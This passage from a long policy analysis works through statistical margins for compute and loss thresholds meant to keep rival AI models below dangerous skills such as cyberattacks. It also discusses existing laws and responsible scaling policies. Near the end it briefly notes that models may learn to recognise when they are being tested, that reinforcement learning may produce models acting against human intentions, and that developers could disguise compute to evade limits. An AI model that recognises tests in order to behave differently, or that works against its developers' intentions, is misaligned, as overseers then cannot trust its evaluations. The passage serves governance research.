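If the best model the outsider can test has an effective compute of 6×10^26 FLOP, and the threshold requires attacks ten times as long as that model can manage, models would cross the threshold at about 1.2×10^28, 5×10^28 or 2.4×10^29 FLOP, depending on the assumption. The rival's 3×10^27 FLOP is below all three, but the comparison holds only if the rival's post-training is no better than the tested model's and its budget for each attack is no larger. AISI's trend fits all three assumptions equally well, and a more precise doubling time would not help choose between them.

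## The gap between a central estimate and a safe upper bound

All three crossing points are above the rival's 3×10^27 FLOP, the nearest by a factor of four. But each is only a central estimate, so the outsider has to decide how far below it a run must be to count as safe.

### An average, one new model and the best anyone could build

Statisticians use several kinds of interval, and confusing them can easily lead to understating a risk. *Coverage Intervals* (Stoudt, Pintar and Possolo, 2021) compares them using a powdered iron ore supplied as a reference material by NIST, the US standards agency. Sixteen measurements from eight bottles gave an average iron content of 67.10 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 66.85 to 67.35 percent. Nine of the sixteen measurements fall outside that interval, because it is meant to contain the true average, not the individual measurements.

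Someone who buys a single bottle needs a prediction interval, which covers one new case. The standard formula gives an interval of about 66.1 to 68.1 percent, four times as wide. A tolerance interval covers a stated share of all cases with a stated confidence. For 95 percent confidence of covering 95 percent of cases, the interval is about 65.7 to 68.5 percent.

The same distinctions apply to models. Suppose the outsider has tested 25 models with the same effective compute as the rival's. On average they succeed on 30 percent of the cyberattack tasks, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The table gives the upper limits if the scores form a bell curve.

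| What the limit covers | Upper limit |
|---|---|
| The true average of such models (95% confidence) | 33% |
| One new model of the same kind (95% probability) | 47% |
| The 98th percentile of such models (best estimate) | 51% |
| The 98th percentile of such models (95% confidence) | 58% |

The threshold is 50 percent, so the choice of limit decides whether the outsider treats the rival's model as dangerous. The prediction limit for one new model would be right if the rival had picked its methods at random from those behind the 25 models. But a rival that wants to break into computers will pick the methods that work best for that, and its model will probably be near the top of the range. A cautious outsider therefore needs a high quantile of what is attainable, plus a margin because the quantile is estimated from only a few models. The prediction limit is enough if the outsider has good reason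 to think the rival is not pursuing the skill. The confidence interval for the average is no use as a safety limit, because it narrows as more models are tested, even if the models differ from each other as much as before.

### Deriving the margin

The margin is easier to work out in compute. Let X be the crossing point's power of ten, so that X is 28 for a crossing point of 10^28 FLOP. Suppose the outsider's uncertainty about X follows a bell curve with centre m and standard deviation s. If it sets a limit d powers of ten below the centre, a run at the limit has already crossed the threshold whenever X is lower than m − d. The probability of that is

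risk = Φ(−d/s)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below x. The risk is 5 percent when d is 1.645·s, so

limit = 10^(m − 1.645·s)

As an illustration, let s be 0.5. The outsider then gives about a two-thirds chance that the true crossing point is within a factor of 3.2 of its best guess, in either direction. The margin is 0.82 powers of ten, which puts the limit 6.6 times below the central estimate. With a central estimate of 10^28 FLOP, the limit is 1.5×10^27, only half of the rival's effective compute. The chance that the rival's model has already crossed is about 15 percent. (The earlier example, with a 5 percent chance of a crossing point below 2×10^27, corresponds to an s of about 0.42.)

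So far the outsider has known the rival's efficiency exactly. If it were also uncertain about efficiency, with a standard deviation of 0.4 powers of ten, the two uncertainties would combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, as long as they were independent:

√(0.5² + 0.4²) = 0.64

The limit would then be about 11 times below the central estimate. If the outsider learns the efficiency exactly, that factor falls from 11 to 6.6, and the outsider can permit runs 1.7 times larger. On a log scale, this removes only about a fifth of the margin, because efficiency is the smaller of the two uncertainties and squaring them gives more weight to the larger one.

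The table shows how much depends on s. All the values are illustrative.

| Source of uncertainty | Standard deviation (powers of ten) | Limit is below the central estimate by | Limit if the central estimate is 10^28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One skill, well understood | 0.3 | 3.1 times | 3.2×10^27 |
| One skill | 0.5 | 6.6 times | 1.5×10^27 |
| One skill and the rival's efficiency | 0.64 | 11 times | 9×10^26 |
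| Ten independent skills, 5% risk in total | 0.5 each | 19 times | 5×10^26 |

The rival's run is within the limit in the first row and over it in the others. The outsider also has to estimate s, usually from few cases. If it estimated both the centre and s from five similar skills with known crossing points, and got s = 0.5, the prediction formula would raise the factor from 6.6 to about 15. With ten such skills, the factor would be about 9.

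### Ten skills instead of one

A treaty or safety rule would probably cover several dangerous skills, and crossing the threshold for any one of them would break it. Suppose ten independent skills all have a central crossing point of 10^28 FLOP and an s of 0.5. If the outsider uses the limit for one skill, each has a 5 percent chance of having crossed, and the chance that at least one has is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40 percent. To keep the total risk at 5 percent, the risk for each skill has to be about 0.5 percent. The limit then has to be 2.57 standard deviations below the central estimate instead of 1.645, which makes it about 19 times lower than that estimate.

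Skills are probably correlated, so a model that reaches one earlier than expected tends to reach the others early too. If the correlation were perfect, ten skills would be no riskier than one and the factor would return to 6.6. Any weaker correlation changes the factor surprisingly little.

| Correlation between the ten crossing points | Limit is below the central estimate by |
|---|---|
| 0 | 19 times |
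| 0.5 | 17 times |
| 0.9 | 11 times |
| 1 | 6.6 times |

An outsider who doesn't know how the skills are correlated loses little by assuming they are independent. Independence is also close to the worst case, because the chance that at least one skill has crossed its threshold can never exceed the sum of the separate chances. Allowing each skill exactly a 0.5 percent chance of having crossed gives a factor of 19.4, however the skills are correlated.

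*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence on the size of the correlation. Cai and colleagues analysed 285 open models from 170 families on 12 benchmarks, and needed four underlying skills to describe the scores: mathematics, following instructions, common sense and logical reasoning. Each family has its own level in each skill, separate from the effect of its models' size and training data, which they compare to an efficiency. Families with a high level in logical reasoning also tended to have high levels in mathematics and common sense, with correlations above 0.5. An outsider who already knows the rival's general efficiency has accounted for much of what the skills share, so the remaining errors should be less correlated than this.

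The number of skills matters less if they have different crossing points. If nine of the ten had central crossing points of 10^29 FLOP, they would raise the total risk at the one-skill limit from 5 percent to only about 5.1 percent. The outsider mainly has to count the skills that models could plausibly reach next.

### Steepness and warning time

The derivation doesn't mention how fast a skill grows. Suppose that a model's success rate depends on compute as

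success rate = σ(k·(log₁₀ C − X))

where k is the steepness and σ is the S-shaped curve used before. The success rate is 50 percent when the power of ten of the compute equals X, whatever k is. If s is 0.5, the limit is 6.6 times below the central estimate for a gentle skill and a steep one alike.

The

 steepness of the curve, k, affects how much warning testers get. With k at 2, a skill goes from 5 to 50 percent success over about a 30-fold increase in compute. If each generation of models has three times the effective compute of the last, that gives testers about three generations of warning. With k at 10, the same rise takes only a doubling of compute, so a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time could be followed by one that succeeds 86 percent of the time. Epoch AI draws similar curves for ordinary benchmarks, using its general index instead of compute, and notes that on a steep curve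 a small gain in capability produces a large rise in score.

Steepness also affects what the outsider can learn from testing its own models. Suppose its best model has an effective compute of 6×10^26 FLOP and the true crossing point is 10^28. On the gentle curve, this model succeeds on 8 percent of tasks. If the outsider knew k and had 200 tasks, it could use that score to locate the crossing point well enough to shrink the margin from 6.6 to about 1.6, at least for models built in the same way. On the steep curve, the model scores zero, which rules out only a crossing point much below 6×10^26. The outsider had already given that less than a 1 percent chance, so its limit rises only from 1.5×10^27 to 1.6×10^27. A steep skill can therefore keep the margin wide, because testers have nothing to measure until models are almost at the threshold.

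### The best measured bound

The margins above depend on an assumed s and an assumed bell curve. Collecting many models and measuring how high their scores reach at each level of compute avoids both assumptions. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, using about 7,000 models released between 2022 and 2026. About 5,000 already had published scores, and the researchers tested the rest. Most of the models had been through post-training, often by people who had downloaded a company's model and adapted it. The six benchmarks covered following instructions (IFEval), hard reasoning problems (BBH), competition mathematics (MATH Level 5), graduate-level science (GPQA), multi-step reasoning about stories (MUSR) and broad expert knowledge (MMLU-Pro).

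For each benchmark they fitted a curve that 98 percent of models should fall on or below:

q(z) = y₀ + L·σ(a + b·z)

Here z is the logarithm of compute, in base 2 or base 10; the fit used the base-10 logarithm of the base model's pretraining compute. The fitted constants are y₀, L, a and b. Because b cannot be negative, the curve never falls as compute rises.

An ordinary fit would run through the middle of the scores, because it penalises misses above and below the curve equally. To reach the upper edge, Zhang and colleagues used a quantile loss, also called pinball loss. If r is a model's score minus the curve's value, the penalty is

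0.98·r when the score is above the curve

0.02·|r| when the score is below it

Suppose that 100 models have the same compute and five of them score above the curve. Raising the curve by a small step saves 0.98 steps' worth of penalty on each of those five, or 4.9 in all, and adds 0.02 on each of the other 95, or 1.9. The fitting procedure therefore raises the curve. When only two models are left above it, the saving and the cost are both 1.96, and the curve stops there with 98 percent of the models below. (In practice they smoothed the corner where the two penalties meet, which makes the fit easier to compute.)

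At 10^24 FLOP, the fitted curves give these attainable scores:

| Benchmark | Attainable score at 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|
| IFEval | 83% |
| BBH | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro | 56% |
| MATH Level 5 | 54% |
| MUSR | 54% |
| GPQA | 42% |

An outsider can also use such a curve to go from a score threshold to a compute limit. If the threshold were 50 percent on GPQA, the limit would be the compute at which the curve reaches 50 percent. Below that limit, no more than about 2 percent of models like those in the sample should pass the threshold.

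The curve can serve as a bound only if it holds for later models. Zhang and colleagues split the leaderboard models into four periods, the last ending in March 2025. They fitted the curve to each period and checked what share of the next period's models fell on or below it. On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MUSR, this share stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 percent. That is good for a forecast from compute alone, but a 2-point error could mean that 4 percent of models exceed the bound, twice the intended 2 percent.

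Compute also improves the bound less than one might expect. Across all six benchmarks, the fitted curve's coverage on later models was off by an average of 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignores compute. The curve's quantile loss was about a fifth lower than the flat line's.

Mathematics was the main exception, with later models continuing to exceed the earlier bound, especially at the high end of the compute range. In a separate fit based on model size and date, the attainable MATH score of a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3 percent at the start of the data to 94 percent at the end. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15 to 52 percent. Some of both gains must come from training models of the same size on more text, which takes more compute, but the MATH bound also rose among models with equal compute. Models without post-training were close to the bound on MMLU-Pro but far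 below it on MATH, so better post-training had much more room to raise MATH scores.

This is a problem for an outsider worried about cyberattacks. Their success is as easy to check automatically as an answer in mathematics, so the upper bound for them may well move in the same way.

The sample is also a poor match for the rival. It consists mainly of models anyone can download. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes only about 6×10^24 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the rival's declared run. Zhang and colleagues checked each curve only over the compute range shared by both periods, so their results do not show whether the curves hold beyond it. Among leading closed models, for which there is less data, GPQA scores still rose clearly with compute but MATH scores did not.

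Zhang and colleagues chose the 98th percentile over the highest score partly because the highest score tends to rise as people release more models, even if the models get no better. They also didn't want a single outlier to set the bound. One adapted version of a small Llama model, called Benchmaxx, scored 83 percent on BBH and 48 percent on MATH, while the next best model built on the same base scored 36 and 8 percent. They don't try to explain this case, but they say isolated spikes like it can come from tuning to a benchmark or from leaked test questions. A developer planning a budget can reasonably leave out such a model, but an outsider has more reason to worry about it, because a rival that specialised in attacks would also look like an isolated spike.

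Finally, a new kind of training recipe could raise the capability attainable with the same compute. Zhang and colleagues say that too many new models would then lie above the old curve, and that a new curve should be fitted. Testing a well-chosen sample of models gives nearly the same curve for about a fifth of the testing budget. But somebody has to release and test the new models first, and the rival's model could be among the first to use the recipe.

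### Testing the argument for a wide margin

The argument for a wide margin assumes that individual skills are much harder to predict than general capability, that the difference is large when measured in compute, and that more data will not remove it. It also assumes that the errors follow a bell curve and that the rival's model resembles the models used to make the estimate.

The best objection is that general indexes already predict single skills well. Epoch AI reports that the benchmark scores predicted from models' ECI match their actual scores very well. If that held for cyberattacks, an outsider who knew the rival's index score would have little uncertainty about its cyberattack capability.

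In Zhu's figures, the simple average that explained 77 percent of the variation in professional and agentic scores still missed by about 0.47 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the typical spread between models on the leaderboard. If that spread corresponds to one power of ten of effective compute, the error is equivalent to an s of 0.47, and the limit has to be 6 times below the central estimate. The three-factor description reduces that only to about 5 times. So an index can explain most of the differences between models and still leave nearly all of the illustrative margin in place.

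Zhu's test may also be easier than the problem an outsider faces. To predict each professional or agentic benchmark, it used the academic benchmarks and the other benchmarks of that type. Zhu says that withholding the whole group would have been a stricter test. An outsider with no cyberattack scores for the rival's model faces that harder task.

A general index may also repeat what the outsider already knows. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* argues that the dominant factor in benchmark scores is largely a stand-in for model size. Zhang and colleagues found that three combined factors accounted for about 95 percent of the variation in their data, but only the first clearly rose with compute. The attainable level of the other two barely changed as compute increased. If a dangerous skill depends on one of those two, knowing the rival's compute hardly helps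 to predict it.

The neural network that Hu and colleagues built is better evidence for a narrow margin. If its errors follow a bell curve, its average error of 2.0 points corresponds to a one-sided 95 percent margin of about 4 points. On a skill that rises by 15 points with each tenfold increase in compute, that margin is equivalent to only a 1.9-fold difference in compute. Single skills are therefore predictable in principle, even though Lourie and colleagues found a regular trend on only 39 percent of tests. But the network relies on early scores from the run it forecasts, so only a developer could get a margin like this for its own model, not an outsider who knows just compute and efficiency.

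Data on released models suggest that an s of 0.5 may be too small. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models without reasoning training, released between 2022 and 2025. They fitted the formula

log-odds of score = constant + b·log C + period effect + developer effect + remainder

and converted the remainder into compute. It shows how efficient a model is compared with what its developer and release date would predict. Models at the 90th percentile used their compute 41 times more efficiently than models at the 10th. On MATH Level 5 the factor was 186. If the remainders follow a bell curve, these figures correspond to an s of about 0.63 and 0.89, and to limits about 11 and 29 times below the central estimate.

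This is close to the outsider's problem, because it shows how much models differ once the developer's average efficiency is known. It probably overstates the uncertainty about a single skill, though, because the remainder includes differences in models' general ability, which the outsider could account for if it knew the particular model's efficiency. Most of the 809 models were small and open, and the compute figures for some large ones were outside estimates. Mertens and colleagues also found that compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. That share is high partly because the compute of the top models grew about 5,000-fold, enough to outweigh even a 41-fold difference in efficiency.

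More data would not remove much of the spread. Cai and colleagues built 95 percent prediction intervals for individual models left out of their fit, and nearly all the intervals contained the true scores. Most were narrow, but those for GPQA and MUSR were wide. The width came mainly from real scatter between models with the same predicted skills, and much less from uncertainty about the fitted constants. Better tests or more information about each model might narrow the intervals. Their data also included smaller models from the same family as each model they predicted, an advantage the outsider may lack.

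Assuming a bell curve matters less at a 5 percent risk than at a very small one. If the uncertainty had the same standard deviation of 0.5 but fatter tails (as in Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom), the one-skill limit would be about 5 times below the central estimate instead of 6.6, because more of the probability would be close to the centre. With ten skills and a risk of 0.5 percent for each, the limits would be about 49 times below the central estimates instead of 19. Fat tails are plausible here, given models like Benchmaxx and training runs that split into successes and failures by chance. An outsider who wants to be very safe about many skills therefore relies on the tail of the distribution, which is the part it knows least about.

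The assumption most likely to fail is that the rival's model resembles the models behind the estimate. Developer B in the earlier example was ten times more efficient at cyberattacks than at an average skill. If the outsider based its central estimate on ordinary commercial models, that advantage alone would exceed the 6.6-fold margin. Testing more commercial models would make the estimate of s more precise but the limit no safer against B. To set a limit that covers B, the outsider would need evidence from models whose developers had tried to make them good at cyberattacks.

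## Setting compute and loss limits when the crossing point is uncertain

Regulators and AI companies have to choose limits before anyone has good evidence of the crossing point, the amount of compute at which a model gains a dangerous skill. How well they need to predict that point depends on what the limit does. A ceiling forbids training runs above a certain amount of compute and treats every model below it as free of the skill. A trigger requires developers to test any model trained with more than a set amount. A spacing rule lets developers increase compute by a fixed factor each time a model is tested and found to lack the skill, and then requires another test.

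### What a false alarm costs

Nobody checks models below a ceiling, so whoever sets the ceiling has to know how early the crossing point could plausibly come. Models below a testing trigger also go unchecked, but a false alarm there leads only to an unnecessary test, not a blocked training run, so regulators can set a trigger much lower than a ceiling.

Suppose that missing a dangerous model does 20 times as much damage as blocking a harmless run, and 1,000 times as much as running an unnecessary test. Blocking a run is then worthwhile once the chance that the model has the skill exceeds about 5 percent, and testing it is worthwhile above 0.1 percent. With a central crossing point of 10^28 FLOP and a standard deviation of half a power of ten, the margin formula puts the ceiling at 1.5×10^27 FLOP of effective compute and the trigger at 2.9×10^26. (The damage ratios are invented, and the calculation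 assumes that the test never misses the skill.)

The lower figure also leaves more room for mistakes. Developer B was ten times better at cyberattacks than its average efficiency suggested, which would move its central crossing point down to 10^27. A run by B just below the ceiling would then have a 64 percent chance of crossing the threshold. The chance would be 14 percent for a run just below the trigger, or 2 percent if the trigger were 10^26.

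Some tests are too expensive to run on every model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes an uplift test for biological weapons in which novices simulate the core steps of an attack with and without a model's help. Regulators need a cheap way to decide which models to test like this.

### Compute thresholds in law

Existing laws use training compute to decide which models face extra rules. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also apply these duties to a model below the threshold.

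California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both set their compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP. They mainly require developers to publish information and report incidents, and the heaviest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU and California count compute used in post-training as well as pretraining.

None of these laws ties its figure to a particular skill or adjusts it for efficiency. An outsider who knew each developer's efficiency could do better by setting one trigger in effective compute and dividing it by each developer's efficiency. If the trigger were 10^26 effective FLOP, a developer three times as efficient as the reference method would have to start testing at 3.3×10^25 FLOP.

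Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue for using compute as a first filter. Compute correlates with capability, developers can calculate it before training starts, and outsiders can partly verify it. A compute threshold also spares small developers, because large runs cost so much. But they think compute is too crude to determine which safeguards a model needs, and would leave that to closer examination, including capability tests. The threshold therefore only has to be low enough that few dangerous models fall below it.

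Sara Hooker argued the same year, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, that such thresholds will probably fail because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. One of Hooker's examples is Llama 3 8B, which outperforms the older Falcon 180B. At six operations per parameter per token, training Falcon took about five times as much compute.

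Knowing efficiency answers part of this objection, because an outsider could correct for Llama's better training. It doesn't help with Hooker's other point, that developers can improve a model after pretraining, for instance by letting it use more compute on each answer. Within months of Hooker's paper, OpenAI's o1 showed how much that could matter.

Hooker recommends that any threshold move with the field, for example by covering a top percentile of each year's models, and that regulators combine compute with other measures of risk. A moving percentile is good for finding the models most likely to have new skills, but it is poor at containing a known skill, because the threshold rises as everyone trains larger models while better methods reduce the compute the skill requires.

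The strongest recent evidence for Hooker's side is Anthropic's disclosure that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models and had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, outside the rules. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and has recommended 10^25 since June 2026. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because the company believes it trains more efficiently, and he considers the greater effect reasonable.

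Anthropic reached a different conclusion from Hooker's and wants a lower compute threshold, alongside rules that also consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up AI research. The lower threshold would cover more harmless models, but the number is manageable. Epoch AI had counted just over 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025.

The disclosure is a bigger problem for agreements that cap compute. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum commenter points out that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning. The commenter cites Plan A, a proposed international framework that would let researchers publish better training methods on the assumption that inspectors monitor every cluster large enough to make those methods dangerous. If a frontier model needs less than 10^26 FLOP, unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough. Another commenter, Vladimir_Nesov, replies that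 Anthropic was describing only "most" of its models, so its strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more.

### Testing at intervals

A spacing rule needs less knowledge of the crossing point than a ceiling because each test supplies new information. Suppose that testers have just established that a model lacks the skill. The central estimate of the crossing point is ten times that model's effective compute, with a standard deviation s of half a power of ten. If the next model has g times as much effective compute, the chance that it has crossed the threshold is

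[Φ((log₁₀ g − 1)/s) − Φ(−1/s)] / [1 − Φ(−1/s)]

The first term is the chance, estimated before the test, that the crossing point lies below the next model's compute. The test ruled out crossing points below the current model's compute, so the formula subtracts their probability, Φ(−1/s), or 2.3 percent, and divides by the remaining 97.7 percent. If compute doubles, the first term is 8.1 percent, and the chance given the test result is 5.8 divided by 97.7, or about 6 percent. If compute quadruples, that chance is 19 percent.

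The table compares this with a ceiling for three values of s. The ceiling is the compute at which the risk was 5 percent before the test, expressed as a multiple of the current model's compute.

| Standard deviation (powers of ten) | Ceiling | Chance of crossing if compute doubles | Chance if it quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.2 times current | 1% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times current | 6% | 19% |
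| 0.9 | 0.33 times current | 10% | 23% |

In the last row, the ceiling would rule out the model that testers have just found to lack the skill. But the risk from one doubling never exceeds 10 percent, however wide the bell curve is. The central estimate affects that risk more than the width does. If the crossing point's true centre is only three times current compute and s is 0.5, a doubling carries a 23 percent risk.

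The risk also grows with each step. If the doubled model lacks the skill, the chance of crossing with another doubling is 14 percent, and with a third it is 27 percent. To keep the risk at 6 percent, the second step could multiply compute by only 1.4. Developers who follow a spacing rule will eventually train a model that has the skill, but if the rule requires a test at every doubling, they will find the skill before compute exceeds twice the crossing point. That guarantee is useful if they restrict access to the model until the test is complete.

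Anthropic adopted a rule like this in 2023, in its first Responsible Scaling Policy. It promised to test for dangerous skills after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements from post-training. The three-month tests matter because a model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet can improve a great deal without better pretraining. Anthropic also planned a sixfold buffer, meaning that its tests should trigger a warning at a skill level that models reach with about a sixth of the compute needed for the dangerous level. If the buffer really is sixfold, a model that doesn't trigger the warning can't become dangerous within one fourfold increase. Anthropic then has to predict only how much more compute the dangerous level takes than the warning level, which should be easier than predicting the compute needed for either one.

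All of this depends on tests that can show a skill is absent. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* warns that such tests are becoming scarce, even though the largest companies justify releasing models partly by citing upper bounds on their risk. It considers testing models on unsolved problems as one remedy. That could work for mathematics, but in cybersecurity an unsolved problem might be a real system that the testers would have to attack.

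Testers also need access to the model, which a rival may refuse. The outsider could still test its own models under the spacing rule, but their failure on a test is weak evidence about the models of a developer with different data and post-training. A regulator can make access a condition of doing business, but a government facing a rival state cannot, so it must either treat the refusal as a warning or use a ceiling with a wide margin.

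### Limits on pretraining loss

Models may also learn to recognise tests, which is part of the reasoning behind OpenAI's proposal to limit loss. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the main passage, in which Pachocki expects models with a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 to know more often when someone is testing them, and admits not knowing what new capabilities they will have. Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and wouldn't cross them until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

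The only assumption behind this limit is that surprising skills come mainly from better prediction, so pausing improvements in prediction gives safety research time to catch up. The limit isn't set at the crossing point of any particular skill, so it requires much less predictability than a ceiling meant to guarantee that a model can't carry out cyberattacks, but it also provides much less assurance.

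A loss limit has one clear advantage over a compute limit, which is that it takes pretraining efficiency into account automatically. Mowshowitz quotes Tenobrus, of METR, who thinks loss is much better because gains in compute efficiency explain so much of the recent speed-up in AI research. The outsider in the running example already knows the rival's efficiency and can convert compute into loss, so the two limits are nearly the same for its purposes.

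The first objections were about units. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into many more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models each predict a passage with a total error of 1,040. If one tokenizer splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,600, the losses per token are 0.80 and 0.65, and a rule that stops models with a loss below 0.70 stops only the second. Several OpenAI employees replied that they had not proposed a specific rule and that adjusting for this is easy. Dividing the total error by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the difference.

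Replying for Anthropic, Kaplan said that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability, not an upper one, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). A limit meant to cap capability needs an upper bound. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that a loss limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan also argues that companies could evade the limit very easily by changing their training in ways that worsen the measured loss without weakening the model. This is tempting because the loss curve is flat. Under the invented scaling law used earlier, a developer with a loss near the rival's 1.858 could hide a 4.5-fold increase in effective compute by making its loss look 0.05 worse.

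Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies into more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments (simulated tasks a model practises on), and says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, a loss limit could make models more dangerous at a given level of capability. But companies already had strong reasons to expand reinforcement learning, and nobody has estimated how much more a limit would make them do.

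Kaplan wants companies to track three things besides loss: general capability after post-training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside auditors working within the companies would verify the figures. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from Anthropic, adds measures of how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute. These measures would make a better limit on the general pace of progress, but they would not show whether a particular model can break into computers. An uncooperative rival would also not let the auditors in.

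Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) assess a simple loss limit in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under this limit, companies would train no models with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They conclude that this would be good, but less good than other ways of slowing AI down. They think auditors could catch crude cheating by reading the training code and data, and by briefly training the model further to bring out hidden skills. Some cases would be hard to judge, such as a company that switches from next-token prediction to predicting several tokens at once.

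They accept that post-training could get around the limit. Existing pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then help build better systems. But they see this as a reason to add further limits later. The disagreement with Kaplan is partly about politics, since a loss limit might lead companies to accept broader rules or give them an excuse to reject any further ones.

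They worry more about what they call overhang. While the limit holds, companies keep discovering better pretraining methods that they can't fully use, and capability could jump if someone steals those methods or the limit ends. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes a similar concern to Anthropic. Suppose a limit lasts two years and the best unused methods triple in efficiency each year. The first run after the limit would then have nine times the effective compute of the last run before it, on the same hardware. In the spacing example, a ninefold step has a 45 percent chance of crossing the threshold.

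Larsen and colleagues reply that a delay is still worthwhile unless the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time did good. They would support the proposal more strongly if it also restricted research into better pretraining methods. Companies could also lift the limit in stages, testing after each doubling of effective compute, if tests could still rule out the skills they feared.
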